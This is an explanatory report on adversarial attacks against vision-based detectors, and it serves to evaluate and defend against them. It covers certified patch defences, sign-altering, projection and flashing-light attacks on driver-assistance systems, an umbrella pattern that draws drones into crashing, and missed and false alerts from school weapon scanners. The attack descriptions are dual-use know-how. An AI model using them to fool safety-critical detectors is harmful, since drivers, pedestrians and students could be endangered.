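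Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD held up fairly well. They think this is because PAD's segmentation model is so complex that an attacker can't easily compute a useful gradient. This offers limited reassurance, because an attacker may find a substitute for the gradient. The resistance of Jedi and Zmask has a stronger basis, because they look for properties that patches seem to need, such as very dense detail. A patch that avoids detection therefore also loses some of its power.

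A defence that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against another. Certified defences aim to remove that uncertainty.

### A certified defence worked by hand

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a stated size can cause a stated error on certain images. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, prove this for image classifiers by covering parts of the image with blank masks. The argument works on a strip of nine pixels, with a patch two pixels wide and four masks, each three pixels wide:

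| Mask | Pixels covered | Patch positions covered completely |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | 1–2, 2–3 |
| B | 3–5 | 3–4, 4–5 |
| C | 5–7 | 5–6, 6–7 |
| D | 7–9 | 7–8, 8–9 |

The table lists all eight possible patch positions, so wherever the attacker puts the patch, one of the four masked images contains none of it. In general, if each mask starts $s$ pixels after the previous one and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the masks must be at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide, which here is $2+2-1=3$.

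One clean image isn't enough, because the software can't identify which image is clean. Suppose the strip shows a stop sign, and a patch on pixels 4–5 makes the classifier label it as a speed-limit sign. Mask B covers the patch, so the classifier outputs "stop". The other three masks leave some of the patch visible, and the classifier outputs "speed limit". A majority vote would therefore wrongly choose "speed limit", three to one.

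PatchCleanser instead checks each minority answer by adding a second mask, and accepts the answer if it stays the same under every second mask. Mask B already covers the patch, so the answer remains "stop" when A, C or D is added. If the minority answer were wrong, say "speed limit" under mask D alone, adding B would cover the patch and change the answer to "stop". The software would then discard "speed limit" and return the majority answer.

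This works if the classifier gives the right answer on the unpatched image under every single mask and every pair of masks. For the strip, that means ten checks. If it passes them all, the software can't return a wrong answer:

- If all the first answers agree, they are right, because one of them came from an image without the patch.
- If a minority answer survives the second masks, it is right, because one of those masks removed the patch.
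- If no minority answer survives, the majority is right. Had it been wrong, the correct answer from the patch-free image would have been in the minority and would have survived.

The proof doesn't depend on the patch's pattern, so knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker, but it does depend on the size and number of patches. No single mask covers a three-pixel patch on pixels 4–6, or both of two small patches at opposite ends of the strip. The checks also need the correct label and an image without a patch, so they can certify the images in a laboratory's test set but not the frame in front of a car.

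### Certified rates for classifiers

On ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, the best version of PatchCleanser certified 66.4 per cent of test images against one square patch covering 1 per cent of the image, 62.1 per cent against a 2 per cent patch and 59.0 per cent against a 3 per cent patch. The guarantee holds wherever the patch is and whatever it contains. With the defence set for a 2 per cent patch, accuracy without an attack was 83.9 per cent, less than a point below that of the undefended classifier. When the patch covers a quarter of the image, the certified rate falls to 20.5 per cent. On a sample of 500 images, the certified rate was 63.2 per cent against one 2 per cent patch but 45.8 per cent against two separate 1 per cent patches.

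PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per image with 36 masks. A faster version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its masks have to be larger and hide more of the picture, and its certified rate was 44.3 per cent. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts the method to images with several labels, still ranks PatchCleanser as the best certified defence of its kind for single-label images.

Some certified methods guarantee only an alarm when a patch has changed the model's prediction. This guarantee is easier to prove, but an attacker who wants to disable the product can keep triggering the alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the alarm guarantee to images that earlier methods couldn't certify, including those that the classifier gets wrong without any attack.

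### ObjectSeeker and its guarantee for detectors

A street scene contains many objects, so a detector needs a different scheme. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then swaps sides. If a patch is on a wall to the left of a pedestrian, some vertical line probably passes between them, so one of the masked images contains the pedestrian without the patch. *ObjectSeeker* then merges the boxes from all 120 masked images with those from the full image. This doesn't require the patch's size or shape, although the proof still applies to one stated size at a time.

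The measure is certified recall, the share of all labelled objects that no patch of the stated kind can hide. These rates are for one square patch covering 1 per cent of the image, with a detector based on the Swin Transformer:

| Test set | Recall without attack | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch over object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (20 classes) | 80% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
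| COCO (80 classes) | 60% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

"Far" means a gap of more than a tenth of the image's height and width. The guarantee is weakest for a patch on the object itself, such as a sticker on a sign or a print on a shirt, because any half-image that removes the patch also removes part of the object.

The guarantee is also limited. An object counts as safe if the software returns a box of the right class that covers any part of it, however small. A box around a pedestrian's foot would qualify, but braking software might not be able to use it. The guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects, so it does not apply to a false stop sign. In a trial on 200 images, the rate for patches over the object fell to 5.1 per cent when there were two patches, each covering half a per cent of the image.

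The size limit is a particular problem for a moving car, because halving the distance to a sticker makes it cover four times as much of the image. A sticker that covers 0.25 per cent of the image at 20 metres covers 1 per cent at 10 metres and 4 per cent at 5 metres, so a certificate for 1 per cent would stop applying once the car was closer than 10 metres.

ObjectSeeker lowered ordinary AP by only about one point, but it runs the detector 121 times for each image. Xiang and colleagues estimate that it could process 25 frames a second with eight graphics processors and other speedups. They suggest using it on recorded video, or on only some of the frames.

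Certified defences can score worse than uncertified ones in ordinary tests. Against one published attack on YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of 69 with ObjectSeeker and 87 with NutNet. NutNet's 87 applies only to that attack, and a new attack could lower it by any amount. ObjectSeeker's certified recall is a minimum for every attack within its assumptions, including attacks not yet invented. A vendor has to decide whether the score against known attacks or the guaranteed minimum matters more for its product, and a buyer should ask which of the two the vendor is quoting.

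### A second sensor

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. A flat printed pattern can change what a camera model reports while leaving a pedestrian's shape and distance almost the same to the other sensors. If a camera system misses 30 per cent of patched pedestrians and a lidar system misses 10 per cent, and the misses are independent, both miss only 3 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

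The 3 per cent applies only if the car responds to a report from either sensor, so it also responds to the false alarms of both. If the car waits for both sensors to agree, it has fewer false alarms, but an attacker can hide a pedestrian by fooling only one. The second sensor also costs money and doesn't help with every object. For example, lidar can detect a flat plate on a pole but can't reliably read the speed limit printed on it.

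An attacker can also defeat the assumption that camera and lidar fail independently. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes objects, such as a traffic cone, whose surface the attacker reshapes by computer and then 3D-prints. Changing the shape alters both the camera's pixels and the lidar's distance measurements, so one object can be designed to fool both models. The team demonstrated this against the combined camera and lidar software of open driving platforms, including Apollo. Making such an object takes more work than printing a sticker, so the second sensor still makes an attack harder. A vendor that relies on the second sensor should test objects designed against both sensors together, since testing each sensor separately would miss this weakness.

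### What it means to repair a detector

A detector's weakness is harder to repair than a fault in ordinary software because it is spread over millions of weights that the detector also uses to recognise objects, so there are no faulty lines of code to correct. Retraining changes those weights and may stop one adversarial patch from working, but an attacker can compute another against the new model. Even after PBCAT training, a new patch lowered the detector's average precision (AP) from 95.4 to 77.6.

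Retraining can be quick, but validation may take much longer. Retraining Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards. Because retraining changes the model's confidence scores, the vendor must choose the confidence threshold again and check that the model hasn't become worse at detecting ordinary objects. The vendor also needs to test the model against new adversarial patterns, because passing a test with the old ones would show little. Showing that failures are rare takes hundreds of drives in each set of conditions.

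The vendor then has to get the new model into products already in use. A model of the same size needs no extra computing power, but some products can't be updated remotely, and the supplier of an old camera module may have stopped supporting it. Patch removal and masking are harder to install, because a processor chosen to run a detector once per frame can't run it 121 times. Adding a second sensor requires new hardware. For some older products, the only practical measures may be to warn operators, restrict where they use the product or replace it. The time this takes affects when a researcher can responsibly publish the flaw.

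## How outsiders have found failures in products on sale

University groups, security companies and a YouTube presenter have tried to fool finished products. They usually can't see the boxes that the detector discards, so they judge the product by its behaviour, such as the sign shown on a dashboard, the speed of a car or the path of a drone. This lets them observe a system-level failure directly. How much a test proves depends on how often they repeated it and whether anyone else knows which product they used.

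### Altered signs

An early attempt came from Harman, which supplies electronics to car makers. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) used their own models to compute altered speed-limit signs, then drove a real car past the signs. They chose speed limits because most commercial systems of the time couldn't read other signs, and they kept the changes to shades of grey so that the signs would look worn. They had expected fewer than 5 per cent of such signs to fool an unknown system, but they report that theirs fooled the car consistently.

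*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, describes tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both used a camera system with the EyeQ3 chip from the supplier Mobileye. The team put stickers with computed patterns on a 35 mph sign, and the car displayed 85 mph. They then reduced the stickers until a single strip of black tape on one digit had the same effect. The tape needed no computed pattern because it only made the digit look more like another.

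The misreading could also make the car speed up. When the driver double-tapped a lever, an early version of Tesla's cruise control set the target speed to the limit the camera had read, and the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but in McAfee's demonstration video the tester brakes well before the car reaches 85. McAfee describes the misreading as highly repeatable and published a separate list of its tests, but its main account omits the number of trials.

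Both vendors thanked McAfee, but neither mentioned plans to fix the existing system. TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding* described Tesla's answer as a refusal to fix that generation of cars, and reported Mobileye's reply that a person could have misread the sign. That is a fair point, but most drivers would realize that 85 mph makes no sense on a 35 mph road, whereas the cruise control accelerated.

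Mobileye told McAfee that its more recent cameras could handle such alterations. McAfee tested a 2020 vehicle with the latest camera and couldn't fool the camera, though it calls this testing very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to Fortune (2020), so the newer camera did not help owners of the older Teslas.

Jia, Lu and colleagues, who devised the FTE attack in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), tested it far more on a public detector than on a product. They filmed more than 1,000 video clips to test their signs, mainly against YOLO v5. They then drove an unnamed 2021 car towards signs made either to escape detection or to be misread. Both attacks worked, but the team confirmed to Wang and colleagues that it had tried each only once.

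The attack later failed in the four-car study. The 2021 car's name hasn't been published, so other researchers can't find out whether that car was unusually vulnerable or the single run was lucky. Wang and colleagues also withheld names, as part of their agreement with the manufacturers, so car owners can't learn from the paper whether theirs is the model that failed.

### Projected images and flashing lights

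An attacker can project a false sign instead of printing one. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers used a projector on a drone to show a 90 km/h sign to a Renault Captur on a city road with a 30 km/h limit. The car's driver-assistance unit, a Mobileye 630 PRO, reported a limit of 90. The researchers also projected 21 other numbers. The unit ignored 15, including 43 and 200, and reported five of the other six as more common limits, such as 80 for 88. It may check each sign against a list of real speed limits, which would block many absurd numbers but not a plausible false one.

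Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested Autopilot, Tesla's advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS), on a Model X with two generations of Tesla's hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3. Autopilot braked when they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road. When they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. At 30 frames a second, that is about four frames, so a sign that appears very briefly can pass whatever check the car makes before responding.

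These are appearing attacks, although they use ordinary pictures rather than computed patterns. Nassi and colleagues argue that the attacks work because nobody trained the models to tell a real pedestrian from a picture of one, not because of a programming error. They suspect that Tesla chose to brake for anything the camera detected, even if radar and ultrasonic sensors found nothing. If so, the extra sensors gave no protection against false objects. The researchers built a separate check that judges an object's light, context, surface and depth, and it recognised 99.4 per cent of the phantoms in their test without rejecting any real objects. Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* (2020) reports that Tesla told the researchers it would not comment on the findings.

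A light can also make a detector miss a real object. Prompted by 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine studied the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) describes how they put emergency lights on an ordinary car and filmed it with the cameras of seven products: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a car from an unnamed manufacturer, and five cheaper driver-assistance devices sold by HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing.

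They then ran four public detectors on the footage. In the Tesla video, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off, but repeatedly fell below 0.4 when they were on. In one pair of frames, the detector SSD gave the car 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them. The scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, in step with the flashing. The effect was strongest in the dark and depended on which lights were used. Faster R-CNN scored the car below 0.4 in about a fifth of frames with a red and blue set, but rarely did so with a blue one. Three trackers, including ByteTrack, failed to compensate for the drops.

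The seven products supplied only the cameras, so the results don't show whether any product's own detector missed the car. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the failure they found may not have caused the Tesla crashes, for which earlier inquiries had named driver distraction as a primary cause. Their work does give vendors a specific condition to test, flashing lights at night, using each product's own camera and software.

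The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had responded badly to emergency lights in some circumstances. Tesla said it appreciated being told, but that adversarial changes to the environment were "outside the scope of our bug bounty program", its scheme for rewarding people who report flaws. That answer treated the weakness only as a security flaw that someone might exploit. It can also be a safety fault when nobody intends harm, because parked fire engines with their lights on are a normal part of driving.

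### A painted wall

On 14 March 2025, the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober posted *Can You Fool a Self-Driving Car?*, a video that Sportskeeda describes as a comparison between Tesla's Autopilot and a lidar system from Luminar. In the best-known test, a Tesla drove into a wall painted to look like the road ahead. ZME Science reports that Autopilot avoided a stationary dummy and another that ran into its path, but hit a child-sized dummy in fog and heavy rain. The lidar system detected the dummy every time.

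Critics accused Rober of faking the crash, and he released what he called the raw footage. NDTV's *YouTuber Puts Tesla's Autopilot To 'Crash Test'. This Happens Next* reports that he said he didn't know why Autopilot switched off 17 frames before the impact, and that his feet weren't touching the brake or accelerator. At 30 frames a second, 17 frames last just over half a second, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 6 metres. Even with hard braking, it needs about 10 metres to stop. If Autopilot was on until then, it had already failed to brake in time, whatever switched it off.

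It is harder to tell from video whether Rober did anything to override the car. Pressing the accelerator, for example, might have stopped it from braking. The car's data could show whether he did, and one critic quoted by NDTV called on Tesla to publish it.

The other objections concern what the test compared. According to Futurism, Luminar had equipped the lidar car, and one YouTuber alleged that it was also paying Rober. The alleged payment wouldn't change what happened to the Tesla, but a supplier's involvement is a good reason for someone else to repeat the comparison. Other critics said that Rober should have used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more expensive system. He used Autopilot, so his result applies only to that product. A repeat with Full Self-Driving or newer hardware could show whether that version stops for the wall, but not whether Rober's run was typical of his own car.

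The wall is also an unusual obstacle because it looks like empty road, and some drivers might not notice it in time either. The fog and rain tests are more relevant to ordinary driving.

### An umbrella that draws drones closer

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested drones that follow a person automatically. The user marks a person in one frame, and a tracking model draws a box around that person in later frames. The drone moves to keep the box the same size, because a smaller box normally means that the person is farther away. When the person being followed opened an umbrella printed with a computed pattern, the model drew its box around a small part of the pattern, and the drone flew closer.

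A simplified calculation shows how far it should go. The height of the true box is inversely proportional to the distance, so if the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction $k$ of its proper height, a drone that started at distance $d_0$ restores the original size at

$$d=k\,d_0$$

Halving the box therefore brings a drone from 12 metres away to about 6. If the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches, the drone can keep moving closer.

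The team bought three drones and made ten flights with each. They counted a flight by how close the drone came:

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 metres | Within 6 metres | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 metres | already within range | already within range | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 metres | already within range | already within range | 8 of 10 |

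The researchers set nine metres as the range for capture with a net gun. Ten flights are enough to show that the failure is repeatable, but not how common it is. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 26 to 88 per cent for six successes in ten, and 44 to 97 per cent for eight in ten, so the figures can't show that the HoverAir is easier to crash than the Neo.

Only one of the printed umbrella designs fooled these drones, and the researchers had computed it on a different tracking model from the others. The umbrellas that failed also covered part of the person, so covering the person is unlikely to explain the result by itself. The remote controller's screen also showed the tracking box shrinking onto the pattern. Flights with a plain umbrella would still have been a useful control.

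The Mini 4 Pro came closer but never crashed. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on whether the tracked movement makes sense. DroneXL (2026) adds that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it could not check its camera against another sensor.

The research team told the manufacturers DJI and HoverAir about the vulnerability, according to the university's announcement, *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* (Bell, 2026). Neither the announcement nor the paper includes a reply from either company. DroneXL asked DJI for comment but had received no answer when it published.

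### What vendors knew, and when

These are the dates on record for the six main cases:

| Product | Found | Vendor told | Public told | Product changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Teslas with Mobileye EyeQ3 | By 2019; exact date not known | Tesla: 27 September 2019; Mobileye: 3 October 2019 | 19 February 2020 | No fix planned for this camera; a newer version resisted limited tests |
| Tesla Model X and Mobileye 630 (projected images) | Not known | Emails from "early May to October 19"; year not given | 28 January 2020 | Not known |
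| Unnamed 2021 car | Not known | Not known | January 2022 | Not known |
| Tesla on Autopilot (painted wall) | Not known | Not known | 14 March 2025 | Not known |
| Seven driver-assistance cameras (emergency lights) | Not known | By May 2025; exact date not known | By May 2025 | Not known |
| Three camera-guided drones | Not known | Before publication; exact date not known | September 2025 | Not known |

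Only McAfee's dates are precise enough to show how long a vendor had before publication. Tesla had 145 days and Mobileye 139, well over the 90 days that McAfee's account mentions. Even so, the newer camera can't be credited to McAfee's report. It was in a 2020 vehicle, and designing, validating and installing a new camera would probably take more than a few months, so Mobileye may have made the change for its own reasons.

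In the projected-image entry, "October 19" could mean a day or October 2019. The difference matters for dating the emails, because the researchers first published in January 2020 and presented an extended version that November. The first version's announcement by IACR (2020), a cryptography association, lists only the HW 2.5 Tesla and the Mobileye unit. Tests on HW 3 appear in the later version. Tesla had replied to the researchers by early February 2020, so it knew about the earlier tests by then, but the dates don't show when it learned of the HW 3 tests.

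In the drone case, the preprint appeared in September 2025, but the university's announcement and the conference presentation came in February 2026. Anyone who followed research papers could have known about the weakness five months before most drone owners were likely to hear of it.

### What each kind of test can show

Academic papers usually give the method and enough figures to judge the result, but some withhold the product's name. Withholding the name protects a vendor that can't fix the problem quickly, and may make the vendor more willing to talk. But it also prevents buyers from avoiding the product and other laboratories from checking the claim. The drone study shows that researchers can publish both the names and the counts.

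A security company can also find failures in products on sale. McAfee named the cars, the camera chip and the dates on which it contacted the vendors. Because such a company benefits from the publicity, its list of tests matters more than its demonstration video.

Viewers of a popular video can learn which product failed and watch it happen, but they see only the runs that the presenter chose to show. One crash disproves a claim that a car always stops for an obstacle, but it can't show whether a software update has since changed the result. The extra footage Rober released answered some questions about the run he had shown, but more runs would have been more useful.

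Some tests, such as the emergency-light study, use a product's camera with somebody else's detector. These tests are easier to repeat and can explain why scores fall. But they are a weaker basis for calling a product faulty, because a public detector may perform much worse or much better than the vendor's under the tested condition.

The published cases are also a poor sample of products. Successful attacks make better papers and videos than failed ones, although Wang and colleagues published mostly failures, and McAfee reported that it couldn't fool the newer camera. A few groups did much of the work. Ben Nassi worked on both the projected images and the emergency lights, and Alfred Chen's group at Irvine worked on the emergency lights, the drones and the four cars. These researchers can buy a small drone or rent a car more easily than they can obtain a weapon scanner, and operators such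 as schools are better placed to find failures in scanners. Outsiders may never have tested a product that has no published failures.

### Evidence of malicious use

The researchers in these cases describe malicious use as possible but do not report observing any. McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time". Nassi and colleagues said in 2020 that nobody had encountered a phantom attack outside research. Xie and colleagues describe how a criminal might bring down a police drone, and how a person being stalked might bring down the stalker's, but they give no example of anyone doing either with a patterned umbrella. The 16 Tesla crashes involved real emergency vehicles, and Feldman and colleagues treat them as safety failures, not attacks.

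None of this is a confirmed attack on a product in use, but one may still have happened. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm involving AI, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, can include only events that somebody recognised and described. An entry about a research demonstration isn't evidence that a criminal has used the method.

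Several things have to happen before an attack becomes a confirmed case. It has to cause something that people notice, someone has to trace that to the object or light, and someone has to make the finding public. If $N$ attacks take place, and these steps happen with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, each depending on the one before, the expected number of confirmed cases is

$$E=N\,q_1\,q_2\,q_3$$

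Two hundred attacks could easily leave no published record of a confirmed case. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of them had a noticeable effect, and that investigators traced 5 per cent of those to their cause and published half of what they found. The expected number of published cases is then 0.5, and the chance of having none is about 61 per cent.

The middle step is probably the hardest. A projected pedestrian disappears when the projector is switched off, leaving nothing at the scene to inspect. McAfee found that many people who saw its taped sign didn't realize anyone had altered it. In a survey of 200 people by Xie and colleagues, only 5.9 per cent picked out the drone umbrella as suspicious. If someone set up flashing lights beside a road to cause a crash, the crash might look much like those that happen without an attacker.

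The lack of recorded attacks is better evidence about frequent, serious attacks than about occasional, minor ones. Sixteen crashes into emergency vehicles prompted a federal investigation, even though nobody had planned them. A series of crashes at one altered sign would probably attract attention too, and the sign would still be there for investigators to examine. Occasional attacks that make a car brake briefly, or let one person avoid a camera, could go unnoticed for years.

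The motive for an attack also differs between products. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can remove or cover it, which requires no knowledge of detectors and affects every driver. Someone being followed by a drone has a stronger reason to carry a patterned umbrella, because it could stop the pursuit without a radio jammer. So the lack of confirmed attacks on road signs is weak evidence about attacks on surveillance cameras and drones.

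## How operators learn that a detector has missed something

A school that runs gun-detection software sees its results every day, which outside researchers can't do, but the errors it notices are mostly false alarms. After an alert, somebody looks at the picture or searches a bag, finds no gun, and knows the software was wrong. If the software misses a real gun, there is no alert to check, so the school finds out only if something else reveals the gun, such as a search, a tip-off or a shot.

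Human review usually doesn't catch missed detections, because reviewers usually see only what the software has flagged. ZeroEyes, whose software scans school camera video for guns, says in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that its monitoring screens stay "absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun. Its staff can reject false alarms but can't notice a gun the software missed, and they could add a miss of their own by dismissing an alert about a real gun.

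The best-known examples come from two American schools, where one detector missed a gun and the other raised a false alarm. There is no evidence that anyone in these or the other school cases below tried to fool a detector with an adversarial object. The cases are still relevant because a miss that someone caused deliberately would be just as hard to notice as an accidental one.

### Antioch High School

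On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school was using Omnilert's gun-detection software on its cameras, but the software raised no alert before the shooting.

Omnilert told Undark that the gun was not in view of any camera running its detection software. Its chief executive had said much the same to NBC News, and so had the school district, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble After It Fails*. If they are right, the model made no error, because it never received an image of the gun, but the product as a whole still gave no warning.

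It is unclear from Omnilert's wording whether a camera that wasn't running the software had the gun in view. The company says there were cameras at the location, and it has since advised schools to turn on detection for every eligible camera. Footage from all the cameras could answer the question, but the public explanation so far comes from Omnilert and its customer.

A student whose arm was grazed by a bullet has sued Omnilert and the company that installed its gun detection system. His complaint, quoted in NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*, alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known that camera placement, angle, lighting and the visibility of the weapon could cause failures. The case could make the footage and the software's logs public.

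The school learned of the failure because the student fired the gun. The detection software issued no alert, and its record would have been the same if he had taken the gun home without firing it. A miss in Utica, New York, came to light in a similar way in 2022. A high-school student brought a hunting knife through entry scanners from another company, Evolv, and police say the student then attacked a classmate with it.

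### Kenwood High School

The false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, left a record accurate to the minute. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice, holding a crisp packet. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) runs as follows:

| Time | Event |
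|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert's software issues an alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 pm | The first police officer arrives |

According to the students' legal complaint, as retold in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapon.

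Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, which the inspector's office said could cause someone to miss the cancellation message. The office recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district said that administrators had received training before the system went live, but the office couldn't verify this because nobody supplied attendance records.

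The inspector's office and Omnilert disagree about what the software reacted to. The office said it reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not the packet. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. Both could have contributed, but a vendor would correct each differently.

The office also found no racial bias. The Banner's explanation is that the software analyzes only a moving object, not a person's race or gender. That reason is weak by itself, because a model can produce more false alarms about one group without receiving race as an input. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would be better evidence. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part.

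Eberhart (2026) reports in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* that the four students sued Omnilert, the school district, the county and several officials on 17 November 2026. The complaint alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the district says she didn't know about it. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four*, the complaint also says that the alert had a confidence score of 90 per cent and that Omnilert's staff approved it before sending it on. No court has ruled on these claims. If the complaint is correct, Omnilert's reviewers and the district's reached opposite conclusions about the same alert within about two minutes.

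The inspector's office found that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's alerts had required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99 per cent false positives. But an alert that didn't require a call isn't necessarily a false positive, since staff might correctly identify a toy gun and see no need for police. The figure also covers only the alerts that the software raised, so it doesn't include any guns the software missed.

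### The pressure to reduce false alarms

After a case like Kenwood, the public focuses on false alarms, and the easiest way to reduce them is to raise the confidence threshold. The students' lawyer says Baltimore County gets 12 false alarms a day, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for*. Spread over the 9,500 cameras the inspector's office counted, that would be about one per camera every 26 months, so even a very low rate on each camera can keep a district's staff busy.

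If the district raised the threshold and false alarms fell to six a day, it could measure the improvement within weeks, but it would have no comparable count of the real guns the software had stopped reporting. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. That is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, as long as a cancelled alert doesn't still bring armed police.

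### What 4,200 alerts a morning leave out

Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, uses Evolv's scanners at the entrances of 27 high schools. People walk through these scanners, so they are not software for ordinary cameras, but their records have the same gap. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools has city* reports that the scanners process about 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30 per cent trigger alerts:

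$$14{,}000\times0.30=4{,}200$$

That is about 156 alerts per school. Assuming, for illustration, that each check took 20 seconds, the district would need more than 23 hours of staff time every morning. Nearly all the alerts come from laptops, cans and drink containers. School officials told a city council committee that the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun so far in the current one.

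The other 9,800 people each morning enter without an alert. Unless staff search some of them anyway, nobody knows what they are carrying. The miss rate is

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{M}{M+F}$$

where $F$ is the number of weapons found and $M$ is the number missed. The district knows $F$ but not $M$. With one BB gun found, these are some of the possibilities:

| Weapons found | Weapons missed | Miss rate |
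|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 99 | 99% |

The district's records would look the same in every row. The uncertainty is even greater for the previous year, when the scanners found nothing. The miss rate that year was 100 per cent if anyone brought a weapon, and otherwise it can't be calculated.

Operators can't tell from the large number of alerts how many weapons the detector misses. A machine that picked 30 per cent of people at random would also produce 4,200 alerts a morning, and it would miss 70 per cent of weapons. Staff who check a bag in a hurry can also overlook a weapon and then record a correct alert as false.

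The district's chief of staff told the committee that the scanners seemed to be acting as a deterrent, because they weren't identifying many weapons. The low count could also mean that few students were bringing weapons even before the scanners arrived, or that the scanners missed them. Comparing the number of weapons found by other means, such as tip-offs and searches, before and after the scanners arrived would give some evidence of deterrence, but it wouldn't measure how well the scanners detect weapons carried through them.

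### Trials with known test items

The most direct way to measure misses is to present the detector with items the tester knows are there. The operator needs written permission from whoever runs the site. The police also need to know about the trial in advance, because an alert can reach them even after it is cancelled, as happened at Kenwood through someone who hadn't seen the cancellation. In a school, adults should carry out the trial with inert items when no pupils are present. They should record whether the software raised an alert, who received it and how long that took.

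Testing each camera in a system even once can reveal where detection is switched off or the view is blocked. But at five minutes per camera, testing all 9,500 of Baltimore County's cameras once would take about 790 hours, so a large district might test a random sample each month. Estimating a miss rate also takes many more trials than people tend to expect, as the calculations for road tests showed.

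Such trials have found serious problems at airports. In 2015 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that officers using body scanners at eight airports had failed to detect hidden threat items in 96 per cent of attempts, according to Defense Daily. Counting ordinary alarms could not have produced that figure. It covers the officers and the machines together, so it doesn't show how many of the failures the machines caused. In a 2020 audit, the inspector general's office found that the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, still wasn't continuously monitoring the scanners' performance after installation.

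The test item has to be something the machine is supposed to detect. An agency report published by the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures from US government whistleblowers, describes officers who took a replica explosive through a body scanner without setting off an alarm. Investigators concluded that the scanner hadn't failed, because the replica was a training aid for staff to look at and handle, and its material was outside the range the scanner was designed to detect. An operator should therefore agree on the test items with the vendor before the trial, because a vendor with a bad result has a reason to object to them afterwards.

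Trials also help little if nobody has to act on the results. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the same inspector general issued a classified report on the TSA in November 2025, and that DHS did not answer letters in December, February and March asking for a response.

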